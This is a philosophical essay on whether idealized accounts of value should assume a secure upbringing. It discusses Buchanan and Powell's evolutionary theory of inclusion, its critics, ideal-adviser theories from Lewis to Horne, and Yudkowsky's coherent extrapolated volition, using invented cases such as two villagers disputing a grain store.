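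A group that is hostile to its neighbours loses trading partners, marriage partners and military allies. Buchanan and Powell argue that prehistoric groups sometimes had opportunities for such cooperation and sometimes faced serious threats. Groups that could adjust to either situation would have done better than groups that were always hostile.

Buchanan and Powell's theory is a reply to writers they call evoconservatives, who think that evolution has put narrow limits on how far people can extend their moral concern. They say that exclusion may be a matter of degree. They also caution that removing threats makes inclusion possible but doesn't guarantee it, because people may still favour their own group without being hostile to others, and may treat their neighbours well only out of self-interest.

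### Does exclusion depend on childhood?

*Toward a naturalistic theory of moral progress* (2016), an earlier article by Buchanan and Powell, presents exclusive morality as a response to threats that people detect during development. A baseline that imagines people safe now would therefore be enough only if their morality keeps adjusting to threat throughout their lives.

In *The Space Between*, the philosopher Ellen Clarke (2019) suggests that Buchanan and Powell should compare exclusion to a trait that can switch on and off throughout life. She thinks this would suit their theory better than the comparison with water fleas, which can develop armour only during a short period and are then fixed in that state for life, with or without it.

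The evidence on war gives her some support, although late childhood and adolescence may still be a sensitive period. Service in the conflict zone changed Turkish conscripts who were already adults. Violence also mostly made people hostile to the group they blamed rather than to outsiders in general, which looks more like learning who the enemy is than like becoming defensive towards everyone.

Buchanan and Powell admit that nobody knows the precise developmental pathway, but they argue that their theory needs only some fairly reliable pathway to exist. Much of the evidence they cite, however, doesn't come from studies that follow people as they develop. They also rely partly on the parasite-stress research, which is weak.

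They also cite Joseph Henrich's market games, and conclude that people without developed markets have few qualms about splitting money very unfairly with strangers. This is too strong, since the Aché and the Au were generous despite trading little. The recipients were also anonymous members of the player's own community, so a low offer is weak evidence of hostility to outsiders. The Greenland study would have been a better source, because it compared how people treated fellow villagers and outsiders.

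Buchanan and Powell also argue from a comparison between chimpanzees, which compete for scattered food and often kill members of other groups, and bonobos, which have plentiful food and are fairly peaceful. They think bonobos evolved to be less aggressive after the two species separated. If so, the comparison supports a link between plenty and peace, but it shows how natural selection changed a species, not how an individual ape responds to its surroundings.

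Clarke also doubts that bias against outsiders has an innate basis. Buchanan and Powell point out that it appears at around age three, and in many cultures. But by that age, children have had plenty of time to notice that their caregivers usually look like them, and to hear adults compare their own group with others. A habit can also be universal without being innate, as cooking is.

Buchanan and Powell concede that nobody has established innateness beyond reasonable doubt. They say their case against the evoconservatives requires only that people have a flexible capacity for moral responses, even if evolution did not select it for that purpose. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks inclusion is impossible, but a theorist choosing baseline conditions needs to know what makes people more or less inclusive, and at what age.

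Clarke offers an alternative account in which morality began with shared childcare. Human infants are helpless for a long time, and their mothers would often have had several dependent children at once, so grandmothers, siblings and others had to help. Sharing childcare takes patience, empathy and the ability to tell whom to trust with a baby. Clarke says this account fits the data but does not claim to have proved it. If it is right, baseline conditions should include good care as well as the absence of threats. The mentoring trial in Cologne and Bonn is consistent with this, since the mentors gave the children time and attention and did not make their neighbourhoods safer. But the researchers did not test whether the children treated outsiders better.

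Part of the dispute is about prehistory. Lewens (2019), in *The Progress of Moral Evolution*, finds tensions in how Buchanan and Powell use the idea of an ancestral environment to which humans adapted. Buchanan (2020), in *Précis*, a summary of his later book *Our Moral Fate*, argues that there were many such environments and that the pressure towards tribalism varied among them. His claim makes a flexible psychology more plausible, but it is an inference about conditions that nobody can observe.

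### Inclusive morality as a luxury good

Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good. They think it can become widespread and stable only where people have overcome the scarcity, disease and insecurity that their ancestors often faced. They don't think prosperity is enough, because people also need ways to persuade each other.

Buchanan and Powell's main example is the British campaign against slavery. Abolitionists arranged speaking tours by freed slaves to refute the claim that Africans were not rational. They sent artists onto slave ships under false pretences to draw the conditions below deck, and gave clergymen ready-made sermons. These methods depended on printing, widespread literacy and a government that responded to public opinion. Buchanan and Powell argue that they also depended on Britain being richer and safer than ever before.

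They add that racism tends to be higher during recessions, and that epidemics make people favour harsh policies towards immigrants. Concern for animals and opposition to slavery also spread at roughly the time productivity began to rise rapidly in Britain and western Europe. This timing is weak evidence, because literacy, cities, trade and government were changing in the same period.

Evidence against the theory is also hard to find. A rich country that mistreats outsiders is not a counterexample, because security is supposed to be necessary for inclusion but not sufficient. Inclusive behaviour in harsh conditions would be stronger evidence against the theory. The Ik, who regularly face a hunger season, took in a widow and her baby from a people who raid them. In Liberia, people with more experience of civil war were less biased against refugees. Buchanan and Powell could answer that neither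 case shows that inclusion can be widespread and stable without security. They say that no theory has to be refutable by a single observation, and that theirs is useful if it explains much of what we want to understand. But that standard would make it difficult to distinguish a true theory from a false one that is flexible enough to fit the evidence.

### When people only believe they are in danger

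Buchanan and Powell predict that people will become less inclusive if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have returned, even if they haven't. Politicians who benefit from hostility can encourage this belief by blaming social problems on a group they portray as dangerous.

The theory includes an explanation of why people are easy to frighten. Suppose a herder meets 20 strangers, one of whom will steal 100 sheep from him if he trusts them. For each honest stranger he shuns, he loses 5 sheep in trade. If he trusts everyone, he loses 100 sheep, and if he shuns everyone, he loses 19 × 5 = 95, so he does better to shun all 20, although 19 of them are harmless. Natural selection could therefore have favoured people who were too quick to see strangers as a threat.

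Such caution can outlast its usefulness. If the herder now lives near a police station and would get most of his animals back, he might lose only 20 sheep to the theft, so he would lose much less by trusting everyone. But he may still react as if he stood to lose 100, especially if someone keeps telling him that he does.

Nazi teachers were told to teach the Golden Rule, but to say that it applied only to "racial comrades". They also taught that Jews were dangerous and less than human. Eugenicists described people in their own societies with "defective" genes as a source of infection, and calculated how much wealth those people's descendants would consume. Buchanan and Powell argue that both groups appealed to fears that had once helped people survive. False fears can also come true, because people treated as enemies may start to behave like enemies.

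The water flea comparison fits this part of the theory poorly, because propaganda can change adults within a few years. Propaganda also works through false beliefs. A German who hated Jews only because he thought they were spreading disease might have stopped hating them if he had learned that they weren't, even without a safer childhood.

### Does the theory concede too much?

Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, thinks that Buchanan and Powell have accidentally agreed with their evoconservative opponents. Sauer points out that people most need to become more inclusive in places with poverty and violent conflict. But if inclusion is a luxury good, it is unattainable in those places, and the evoconservatives are right "where it matters most". Inclusion was also supposed to help bring about the peace and prosperity that make it possible.

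Sauer suggests two ways around the problem. The first is to rely on emotions that are easier to redirect than sympathy. For example, people have stopped being disgusted by interracial marriage, and some have become disgusted by cruelty. Sauer argues that redirecting such emotions can reduce discrimination even if people's sympathy for strangers does not grow. But relying on disgust is risky, because propagandists exploit it when they compare people to rats or cockroaches. Sauer acknowledges that disgust may also be less flexible than he supposes.

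His second suggestion, to rely on institutions, is more convincing. Millions of people cooperate to make something as simple as a pen, and hardly any of them need to care about the others. Markets and elections can put selfish motives to good use without first making people kinder.

Buchanan and Powell already partly answer Sauer's objection. They agree that harsh conditions and exclusive attitudes reinforce each other, but argue that better farming, public health and institutions can break the cycle. A vaccination programme, for example, can reduce disease even among people who still distrust foreigners. They recommend reducing disease, improving physical security, and creating institutions that let groups cooperate peacefully, which is close to Sauer's own solution. His objection still applies to the poorest and most violent places, where persuasion alone is unlikely to work.

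His objection also matters less for an idealization procedure, because the theorist can imagine people who grew up in safety. However, the theorist can't use Sauer's solution. A market can get food to strangers without anyone caring about them, but a theorist who asks what people would want for strangers needs to know whether those people care about them.

### Family, friends and local attachments

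The philosopher Kim Sterelny agrees that evolution has left human morality flexible, but objects that Buchanan and Powell beg the question against people who think obligations depend on relationships. Suppose Samuel can afford only one operation, and must choose between his cousin and a stranger who needs it slightly more. He chooses his cousin because he thinks only family has a claim on his savings. Buchanan and Powell might explain his view by saying that his ancestors or neighbours lived with scarcity. This would not show that he is wrong, and Samuel could equally well explain their concern for strangers by saying that they have had comfortable lives.

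Sterelny adds that a fully naturalistic theory would have to identify the natural facts that make moral claims true, and that Buchanan and Powell haven't done this. He doubts that such an account would support their liberal views. His objection resembles Korsgaard's reply to Morris that explaining a value doesn't justify it.

In *Reply to Comments*, Buchanan and Powell (2019) acknowledge that critics question whether greater inclusion is progress and whether their theory is naturalistic. They had already answered part of the objection about inclusion in a footnote to their book, which says that more inclusion is not always better and that a good theory should not neglect special moral ties. The book's account of progress is also deliberately open-ended. They argue that there are several kinds of moral progress and that, because people make mistakes about morality, we should be wary of fixing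 its content in advance.

This makes their position more modest, but it doesn't determine what Samuel should do. They admit they still need a way to distinguish when greater inclusion is progress from when it is the opposite. Their theory explains when people are likely to become more inclusive, so it can't settle this question by itself.

In their largely favourable review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Brownstein and Kelly (2019) raise a related concern. They argue that attachments to family, friends and neighbourhood are part of a good life and need not involve hostility to anyone. They cite a study of about 1.55 million people in 166 countries, which found that strong social relationships were "virtually necessary" for being very happy. The large markets and states that helped inclusive values spread may also have weakened the communities in which people form such relationships.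 If so, secure modern conditions could produce moral losses as well as gains.

This is a possibility more than a finding. The happiness study shows that relationships matter, but it doesn't show that modern institutions damage them. Brownstein and Kelly also don't think local attachments and concern for strangers have to conflict. But a theorist who assumed secure conditions would need to say whether those conditions include a close community as well as wealth and safety.

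Buchanan and Powell think that moral progress in the full sense requires people to reason about their norms, and they say theories of cultural evolution neglect this reasoning. Brownstein and Kelly reply that these theories can include deliberate reasoning, and they see no reason to discount an improvement that came about in another way. They also warn that climate change could cause both real hardship and a widespread perception of hardship, which on Buchanan and Powell's theory would make people much less inclusive.

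### Better judgement or preferred conclusions?

A theorist could favour secure conditions because people judge better in them, or because people in them reach conclusions the theorist already accepts. Khader takes the second approach, at least in part. She uses her theory of flourishing to decide which conditions are bad, although she expects people like Rina to help work out what it requires.

Buchanan and Powell argue that threats make people overestimate the danger from outsiders, and they associate exclusive attitudes with dogmatism and an unwillingness to notice contradictions in one's own beliefs. If security makes people more accurate and open-minded, a theorist has a reason to favour secure conditions, whatever those people conclude about strangers. Researchers could test this by asking questions with known answers, such as how many crimes immigrants commit.

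But the link between exclusion and dogmatism doesn't show that growing up in safety improves judgement. Safety may also cause mistakes, since someone who has never lived through a raid may underestimate the risk of one. And the herder who shuns 20 strangers has not necessarily reasoned badly, because his caution is sensible given what he stands to lose.

The argument from better judgement is also limited, because the choice of baseline matters most when people know the facts and still disagree, like Samuel and someone who would pay for the stranger's operation. It is much harder then to show that the person with the safer upbringing is judging better, unless we have already decided which of them is right.

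Clarke suspects that Buchanan and Powell rely on liberal values they have not fully defended. If cooperation were all that mattered, the ideal society might be a human beehive whose members had no lives of their own. Buchanan and Powell would reject such a society, and they say that there is more to morality than inclusion. But Clarke thinks they should be more explicit about the value they place on individual freedom.

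Khader and Buchanan and Powell can rely on moral conclusions without serious difficulty, because none of them defines value as what people would want under ideal conditions. A theorist who does define it this way can't assume a safe childhood for everyone on the grounds that it makes people care about strangers, because that would treat concern for strangers as valuable before the procedure had begun. Assuming only that nobody is starving would be less risky, since Samuel and his critics could both accept that Rina should have more rice, but they would not both accept a baseline chosen to make people like Samuel spend their savings on strangers.

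## Ideal-adviser and dispositional theories of value: whose dispositions count

In 1989 the philosopher David Lewis defined a value as anything we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. A theorist who accepts this definition has no separate list of values for deciding whose dispositions count. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999, a reprint of the 1989 paper) lists five questions the definition raises, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

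Such definitions appeal partly because they connect value with motivation. Michael Smith explained the problem they address in a symposium with Lewis and Mark Johnston, *Dispositional Theories of Value*. A moral judgement seems to be a belief, but it also seems to give the person who makes it some motive to act. Motives involve desires, and a belief about the world doesn't normally guarantee a desire. The connection between judgement and motive is easier to explain if the judgement is a belief about what we would desire under suitable conditions.

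A made-up case shows why it matters who counts as "we". Tomas grew up through a famine and Clara grew up with plenty, and they now run a village grain store together. The next village has lost its harvest and asks for a tenth of the grain. Giving it would leave their own village with a one-in-fifty chance of running short. They both know this and know how hungry the neighbours are. Clara wants to give the grain and Tomas wants to keep it.

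### Imagination and "we"

In Lewis's definition, as Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?*, to value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. The definition's ideal conditions are those of full imaginative acquaintance, in which we accurately imagine what it would be like for the thing to be real. Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that this requires completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every fact.

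Both parts of this account could bring Tomas and Clara closer to agreement. Tomas might want to keep the grain but wish his old fear influenced him less, in which case he may already value giving. Clara has never been hungry, and she might take the one-in-fifty risk more seriously if she accurately imagined a month without food.

If they still disagree, the answer depends on who "we" are. Lewis allowed "we" to refer to a smaller group when people's dispositions differ, even to the speaker alone. If "we" includes both Clara and Tomas, neither giving nor keeping is a value, because they wouldn't both value either one. If it doesn't, giving is a value for Clara and keeping is a value for Tomas.

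In *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, Vallentyne (1995) considers a similar gap in theories of right and wrong. If some of the relevant people would approve of an act and others would disapprove, the act may be neither permissible nor impermissible. Vallentyne thinks a theory can tolerate a limited number of such cases but becomes implausible if there are too many. The evidence on markets, punishment and war suggests that there could be many, unless ideal conditions removed most of the differences.

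### Fixing "we" to people as they are

Lewis's definition also invites the objection that cruelty would be good if we were disposed to value it. The usual remedy is rigidification, which fixes the word "we" to people as they actually are. Vallentyne's discussion of wrongness shows how it works:

1. Begin with a flexible definition, on which an act is wrong if the people in the agent's own world would disapprove of it.
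2. Imagine a world where some change in the atmosphere has made everyone approve of torture for fun. On the flexible definition, torture is permissible there.
3. Now define a wrong act as one that people *as they actually are* would disapprove of. We then judge torture in the imagined world by our own dispositions, so it is wrong there too, and the people who approve of it are depraved.
4. Ask which feature of torture we disapprove of. It might be the pain. The rigid definition uses our disapproval only to identify this feature, which would still make an act wrong if nobody disapproved of it.

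Vallentyne compares this to water. We can identify water as the clear stuff in our rivers, but that stuff is H₂O, and if rivers had contained something else, it would not have been water. He concludes that rigid theories are really a form of objectivism, because they make wrongness a feature of acts that has no essential connection with anyone's reactions.

Rigidification therefore prevents a government from making cruelty good by drugging everyone until they enjoy it. But Lewis thought it only made the worry harder to express. The people in the imagined world can also define value by their own dispositions "as they actually are", and they will conclude that we are the depraved ones. Lewis said his theory did not quite imply that other dispositions would have made other things valuable, but it came "too close for comfort".

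Some philosophers prefer the flexible version. In *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, López de Sa (2006) argues that values are flexible in the same way as humour. He thinks *The Simpsons* would stop being funny if our sense of humour changed so much that it no longer amused anyone. This is easier to accept for jokes than for torture, and he admits that people's intuitions about moral cases differ. McDowell replies that a world where we couldn't recognize goodness is no counterexample to objective values, because a defender of such values needn't claim that they affect people who are blind to them. One could use this reply to argue that famine had blinded Tomas to the value of giving, or that plenty had blinded Clara to the value of caution.

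Rigidification doesn't settle the dispute between Tomas and Clara, because both are actual people. It stops value from varying with people's responses in imaginary worlds, but the variation that matters here exists in the actual world. Koons raises this worry in *Response Dependence*, noting that people's responses may vary between cultures and eras. A theorist who rigidifies still has to decide whose responses to fix.

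Lewis also denied that we could be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value the wrong things. He asked anyone who disagreed for a detailed story about a particular case. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, gives the example of someone who cares about having extremely clean and tidy surroundings but doubts that this is of great value. Lewis could answer that this person may not want to care about tidiness so much, in which case they don't really value it. Svavarsdóttir thinks he has not shown that his theory captures our ordinary concept of value, though it might be defensible as a proposal to reform that concept.

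### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person vividly and repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind without anyone telling them what to want. The repetition is supposed to work like the extinction of a conditioned response, as when a dog stops salivating at a bell that no longer brings food.

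Brandt thought that early deprivation gives people exaggerated desires that this process would remove. Someone who went hungry as a child may need full cupboards long after food has become cheap. If he reminds himself often enough that the shop will be open tomorrow, a half-empty cupboard should stop alarming him.

Tomas could likewise remind himself that his village would have enough grain 49 times out of 50. If his reluctance to give is left over from childhood, it might fade. But the remaining risk is real, and he knows better than Clara what running short would be like. If he stayed cautious despite the reminders, Brandt would have to call his caution rational.

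Clara's attitudes are also products of conditioning. She grew up without ever seeing an empty store, and vivid reminders of famine might make her less generous. Brandt's test therefore doesn't favour her childhood in advance, even though he singled out deprivation as a source of irrational desires. Unlike Khader's definition of an adaptive preference, Brandt's test doesn't depend on what Tomas would want after living in better conditions.

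Brandt saw that almost any learned desire could fade under such treatment, including affection for one's mother and a liking for Christmas carols. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that the process "would actually diminish it". Adrian Piper, who quotes this in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that a claim about what *would* happen is still hypothetical. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem, because a hypothetical claim can still be true or false. The practical difficulty is that we don't know which attitudes formed during a childhood in famine would fade.

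Brandt also argued that people who had been through cognitive psychotherapy would choose to live under a utilitarian moral code. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper argues that this choice depends mainly on whether they were benevolent to begin with. If she is right, the therapy would correct any mistakes Tomas and Clara make about the risk but leave in place any difference in how much they care about the neighbours.

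### Railton's adviser and Smith's convergence

A fully informed person may not want what an ordinary person needs. An essay co-written by crazy88 on the forum LessWrong gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. The fully informed version of this person already knows the time, so they don't want to look it up. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the ideal self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning.

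Railton also wanted an account of a person's good that would not be "intolerably alienating", so the adviser has to be a better-informed version of the same person. Tomas's adviser might tell him to keep the grain because he will sleep badly if the store is a tenth empty, while Clara's might tell her to give it away. The two advisers don't contradict each other, because each is describing what is good for the person they advise, and that can differ between people.

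For moral rightness, Railton used a separate standard that gives equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. The neighbours' hunger then counts whether or not Tomas cares about it. The verdict depends much less on his childhood because of this equal weighting, not because Tomas has been given more information.

On Smith's theory, as Parmigiani (2023) explains in *En torno al incierto papel de la relatividad agencial*, something is valuable if any rational agent with a fully informed, coherent and unified set of desires would desire it. Tomas and Clara would therefore have to agree once their desires met these conditions. Smith thinks people might agree, because they gain and lose desires when they try to justify them systematically. Tomas, for example, would have to explain why a small risk to his village matters more than certain hunger in the neighboring village, and he might remember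 hoping for help from that village when he was young.

But he could also adopt the principle that every village should look after its own people first, and accept that his neighbours would have been right to refuse him. That position is coherent, and it is unclear what further reflection would make him give it up. If he and Clara never converged, neither giving nor keeping would be valuable in Smith's sense, and if people never converged on anything, nothing would be valuable in that sense.

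In terms of the earlier formula, Smith requires P(f(g, B)) to be the same for every baseline B. If it is, the theorist doesn't have to choose between childhoods. The studies of real people can't refute this convergence, since none of their participants was fully informed and coherent, but they do make it hard to assume without an argument. Smith has since revised parts of his theory but still accepts a similar dispositional theory of value.

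### Living both childhoods

An ideal adviser could perhaps settle the matter if she knew firsthand what both childhoods were like, but David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that one person could know all the relevant experiences this way. In Sobel's example, someone who has already kissed many times can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like, because she can no longer experience a kiss as a person who has never kissed anyone.

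The order in which someone experiences different upbringings can also affect how she judges them. Someone who lived through famine first would experience plenty as a relief, while someone who lived through it second would know what she had lost. Five lives can be experienced in 120 different orders, and the requirement of full information doesn't specify which is right.

Sobel considered an adviser who lives several lives in turn, forgetting each before the next begins and remembering them all at the end. He objected that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and that the process might drive the adviser insane. An adviser used to perfection might also judge an ordinary life not worth living, much as someone might judge life after a brain injury by comparing it with life before. An adviser who grew up with plenty could make a similar mistake about life in a poor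 village.

Rosati's point about character is more important for the choice of baseline conditions. Anyone who receives information already has a personality, and a fearful person and a bold one may react differently to the same memory of hunger. The theorist can't avoid this by giving the adviser no personality, because then there would be nobody to react. So even if an adviser could remember both childhoods perfectly, the theorist would still have to choose the adviser's personality.

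The objection about experience is weaker against Lewis's version, because it requires people to imagine a particular thing accurately rather than live every possible life. But Tomas and Clara would still imagine it with the characters they have.

### Enoch's watch and Sobel's ice cream

In 2005, David Enoch asked the more basic question of why we should improve our desires first if they are what makes things good. According to Sobel's summary, he compared idealizing a person to checking the battery in a watch. Checking the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to repair it. Enoch concluded that theorists who improve our desires must either treat them as a guide to independent facts about value or find another reason for the improvement.

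Lewis had pointed out that when we are unsure whether something is good, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch answered that we probably do this because we assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. He conceded that his objection doesn't work against philosophers who want to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Svavarsdóttir thinks Lewis could defend that kind of project. In *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, Lillehammer had earlier examined theories of reasons that need no independent normative facts and found none satisfactory.

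Sobel replied with an analogy to tasting ice cream. To find out which flavour you like best, you might clean your palate between samples and make sure that you can't still taste toothpaste. These precautions ensure that you are reacting to the ice cream as it really is, without assuming that there is a correct favourite. Similarly, Sobel argued, a desire based on an accurate understanding of an option is more truly a desire for that option. He made this case only for theories of a person's own well-being, although he thought it would extend to reasons for action. Enoch continued to press the challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, emphasizing that these theorists rarely count all of our actual responses and instead privilege some of them.

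Sobel's reply gives a convincing reason to supply information, but not to choose one upbringing over another. Cleaning your palate removes the taste of toothpaste but not a liking for sweet things that you acquired in childhood. Tomas and Clara can both understand what giving the grain would involve, so accuracy gives the theorist no reason to prefer either of them. A theorist who chose Clara because she cares more about strangers would be using a value judgment made independently of the procedure to decide what the procedure recommends.

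### Too many selves

In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) argues that even one person has several ideal selves. His example is Greenie, who wants health, good relationships and an interesting life, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. With full information, she might become a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology. She might also become a violent eco-terrorist who finds the work meaningful and enjoys her comrades' company. Each of these selves could be coherent and well informed, yet some would be horrified by others.

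We could choose the ideal self closest to the actual one. Horne objects that several selves may be equally close, depending on whether we measure closeness by how many of the actual self's values each one keeps or by how strong those values are. He also sees no reason to favor the closest self, since idealizing was meant to correct the actual self's mistakes.

Another way is to let the ideal selves vote. Suppose nine versions of Tomas rank three options, which are to give the grain, lend it or keep it:

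| Number of selves | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Keep | Lend | Give |
| 3 | Give | Lend | Keep |
| 2 | Lend | Give | Keep |

If only first choices count, keeping wins with four votes, even though five of the nine selves like it least. If each first choice earns two points and each second choice earns one, lending wins with 11 points against 8 for each of the others. Horne thinks such technical problems can be solved. His main objection is that the result might have too little connection with what the actual person wants. The theorist would also have to decide which selves may vote, and adding a few who had never known famine could change the result.

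Horne's own solution is to let the actual self choose which ideal self has authority over it. This suits someone like Greenie, for whom deciding what to do is partly deciding who to be. But Tomas would choose with the attitudes that the famine gave him, which might lead him to give authority to a cautious self. Each person gets an answer, but that answer still depends on upbringing, and the proposal has no rule for cases where Tomas and Clara choose differently.

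Andy Egan's theory concerns this last kind of disagreement. If "valuable" just meant "valuable to me", Tomas and Clara would not be contradicting each other, just as two people on the telephone don't when one says "It's raining here" and the other says "It isn't raining here". Dreier thinks that treating moral words like "here" leaves a problem about disagreement, even in the best versions of that view. Egan proposes instead that people who make value judgements ascribe a property to themselves. Clara accepts that she is someone who would value giving under ideal conditions, and Tomas denies that he is.

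On Egan's view, Clara and Tomas are talking about the same thing, and we don't have to conclude from differences in people's dispositions that nothing is valuable. But the thought that Clara accepts and Tomas rejects can be true for her and false for him, just as "I am left-handed" can be true for one person and false for another. Egan's theory explains how they can disagree without either being mistaken, but it doesn't provide a single verdict for theorists who need one.

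### Knowing where hostility came from

Full information includes facts about oneself, and learning where an attitude came from might be enough to change it. Emre, an imaginary veteran like those in the Turkish study, was sent to the conflict zone by lottery and has disliked Kurds since he fought there. If he dislikes them because he thinks they all supported the men who shot at him, learning how he formed that belief might lead him to check whether it is true.

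But he might have no such belief and simply feel hostile. Someone who knows that she fears dogs because one bit her when she was five may still fear them. Brandt's method relies on repetition partly because thinking about the cause once often doesn't remove the feeling. Emre might also endorse his hostility and say that combat taught him something people in peaceful towns don't know.

The real veterans presumably knew they had fought in a war, and the difference in their donations was still there at least a decade later for most of them. This is weak evidence, though, because the researchers did not ask them to reflect on how the war had affected them.

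The theories also disagree about whether the hostility has to disappear. Brandt would count it as rational if it survived cognitive psychotherapy. On Lewis's theory, Emre would not value the hostility if he still felt it but wished he didn't, so learning its cause could change what he values without changing what he feels.

The same lottery sent Emre's friend Deniz to a quiet base in the west, and Deniz has nothing against Kurds. If Emre should distrust his hostility because it came from a random draw, Deniz should distrust his goodwill for the same reason. They could argue about whose picture of Kurdish families is more accurate, and Emre might well lose. But if they agreed on all the facts and still felt differently, they could not tell whose attitude to trust from how each of them came to have it.

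## Coherent extrapolated volition: the upbringing it assumes

Emre and Deniz might settle their disagreement if they spent another fifty years talking to each other and to Kurdish families. One proposal for artificial intelligence would simulate something like this for everyone alive. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should aim at if its programmers could give it any goal. He thought that programmers who wrote down moral principles would get some wrong, and that everyone might have to live with the mistakes forever. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI should instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act where people would agree.

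Yudkowsky defined it in what he called poetic terms, then explained each clause:

- "Knew more": Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so helping Fred means giving him box B.
- "Thought faster": with another week to think, or a better brain, people might find easier ways to get what they want.
- "Were more the people we wished we were": Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. His volition does not include the murder.
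- "Had grown up farther together": the simulated people influence each other as they develop.
- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": if the outcome depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI leaves their options open.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": strength and clarity matter as well as numbers. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%.
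- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": the AI ignores desires that people would not want it to count.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

The first two clauses resemble the full-information theories of Brandt and Railton. The fourth adds other people.

### Growing up together

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate who you would become living among other people, because a prediction that had you making all your decisions alone in a padded cell would be less accurate. He also wanted to include the social forces that make people nicer. But people could reject some influences, such as the most appealing trashy television.

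The evidence supports him on the importance of company, and it also suggests that the choice of company matters. Children in Cologne and Bonn lied less often if researchers had offered them a mentor, and the Hadza seem to give about as much as their current campmates do.

The word "farther" means that the simulation continues from the present, adding to the upbringing people have had rather than replacing it. Yudkowsky described giving a mind new knowledge, a year to think and fifty years of growing up. Emre would start those years with his memories of combat, and Tomas with his memories of famine.

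Yudkowsky also did not specify the simulated people's surroundings. They might have plenty to eat or face a hunger season, and they might trade with strangers or rarely meet any.

### Fred's education

Yudkowsky's harder example also involves Fred, who is now a hunter-gatherer from a place that has never heard of AI. (Its name, the Islets of Langerhans, is a joke about the pancreas.) Someone asks what code Fred would want a superintelligence to run. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible versions of him would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of such difficulties:

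- Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. The many AIs that Fred might write are an example.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person today. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible.

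Fred's education is in effect a second upbringing, so his teachers and classmates could affect which AI he writes. Some of his wishes don't require that education. For example, he has never heard of a paperclip, but he wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

### Whose minds, and who judges them

CEV takes as input the minds of everyone now alive. Yudkowsky defended this as fair by imagining al-Qaeda terrorists programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanting to avoid a terrible mistake. We wouldn't want them to extrapolate only the men they considered wise, so we shouldn't extrapolate only our own favourites either. He said that programmers who selected people by their own standards of wisdom and kindness would be "taking over the world by proxy". By this argument, programmers can't favour Clara over Tomas on the grounds that her childhood was safer.

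But the result still depends on history even when everyone is included. If there had been another war in the last century, there would be more people like Emre. Their wishes could also have more influence than those of an equal number of other people, because Yudkowsky thought wishes should carry more weight when people feel more strongly about them. He gave no formula, but if we multiply the number of people by the strength of their preference, 10 people with a preference of strength 10 outweigh 60 people with an opposing preference of strength 1, by 100 to 60.

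Infants are a special case because they have had hardly any upbringing. Yudkowsky pointed out that a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an ordinary adult. That plan comes from genes and parents, and extrapolating the infant alone might produce something very strange. He would let the extrapolated majority decide what should happen, so adults' wishes would determine the childhood that an infant's extrapolation assumes.

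The extrapolated people also judge which influences count as improvements. Yudkowsky saw that this could become circular, since you can't ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser. He proposed proceeding in rounds, which have to start with "your current self". The AI works out what you would call wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then does the same for the resulting person, until the answers stop changing.

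A made-up example shows why people's starting dispositions could matter. Suppose Clara's concern for strangers is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Tomas's is 0.4. In each round, anyone above 0.5 wants to care more and moves halfway to 1, while anyone below 0.5 thinks strangers are a distraction and moves halfway to 0. After three rounds, Clara is at 0.95 and Tomas is at 0.05, and each approves of the change. If they both moved halfway to 0.7 each round instead, they would end at about 0.69 and 0.66. Nobody knows which pattern real people would follow.

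Yudkowsky wrote that the different definitions of volition programmers might start with "may fall into different self-consistent attractors", or may all lead to essentially the same result. He would have accepted any of several endpoints that were good to live in. He was discussing definitions, but people's starting characters could also lead to different endpoints. The extrapolated people at each endpoint might then endorse the procedure that led there (self-ratification), but their endorsement would not show that the other endpoints are mistaken.

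### Why wishes might agree

Yudkowsky gave one reason to expect agreement that doesn't depend on everyone having had the same childhood. He argued that Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, so their hatreds cancel out, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi, add up. Research on war gives this some support, since violence mostly makes people hostile to the particular group they blame. But favouritism might not cancel out in the same way. People who put their own group first could all agree that every group should look after itself, which would leave Tomas's hungry neighbours without grain.

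Yudkowsky also considered a case where only 20% of people are nice, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might then allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to bias the procedure against it, because he did not trust programmers to correct humanity's choice.

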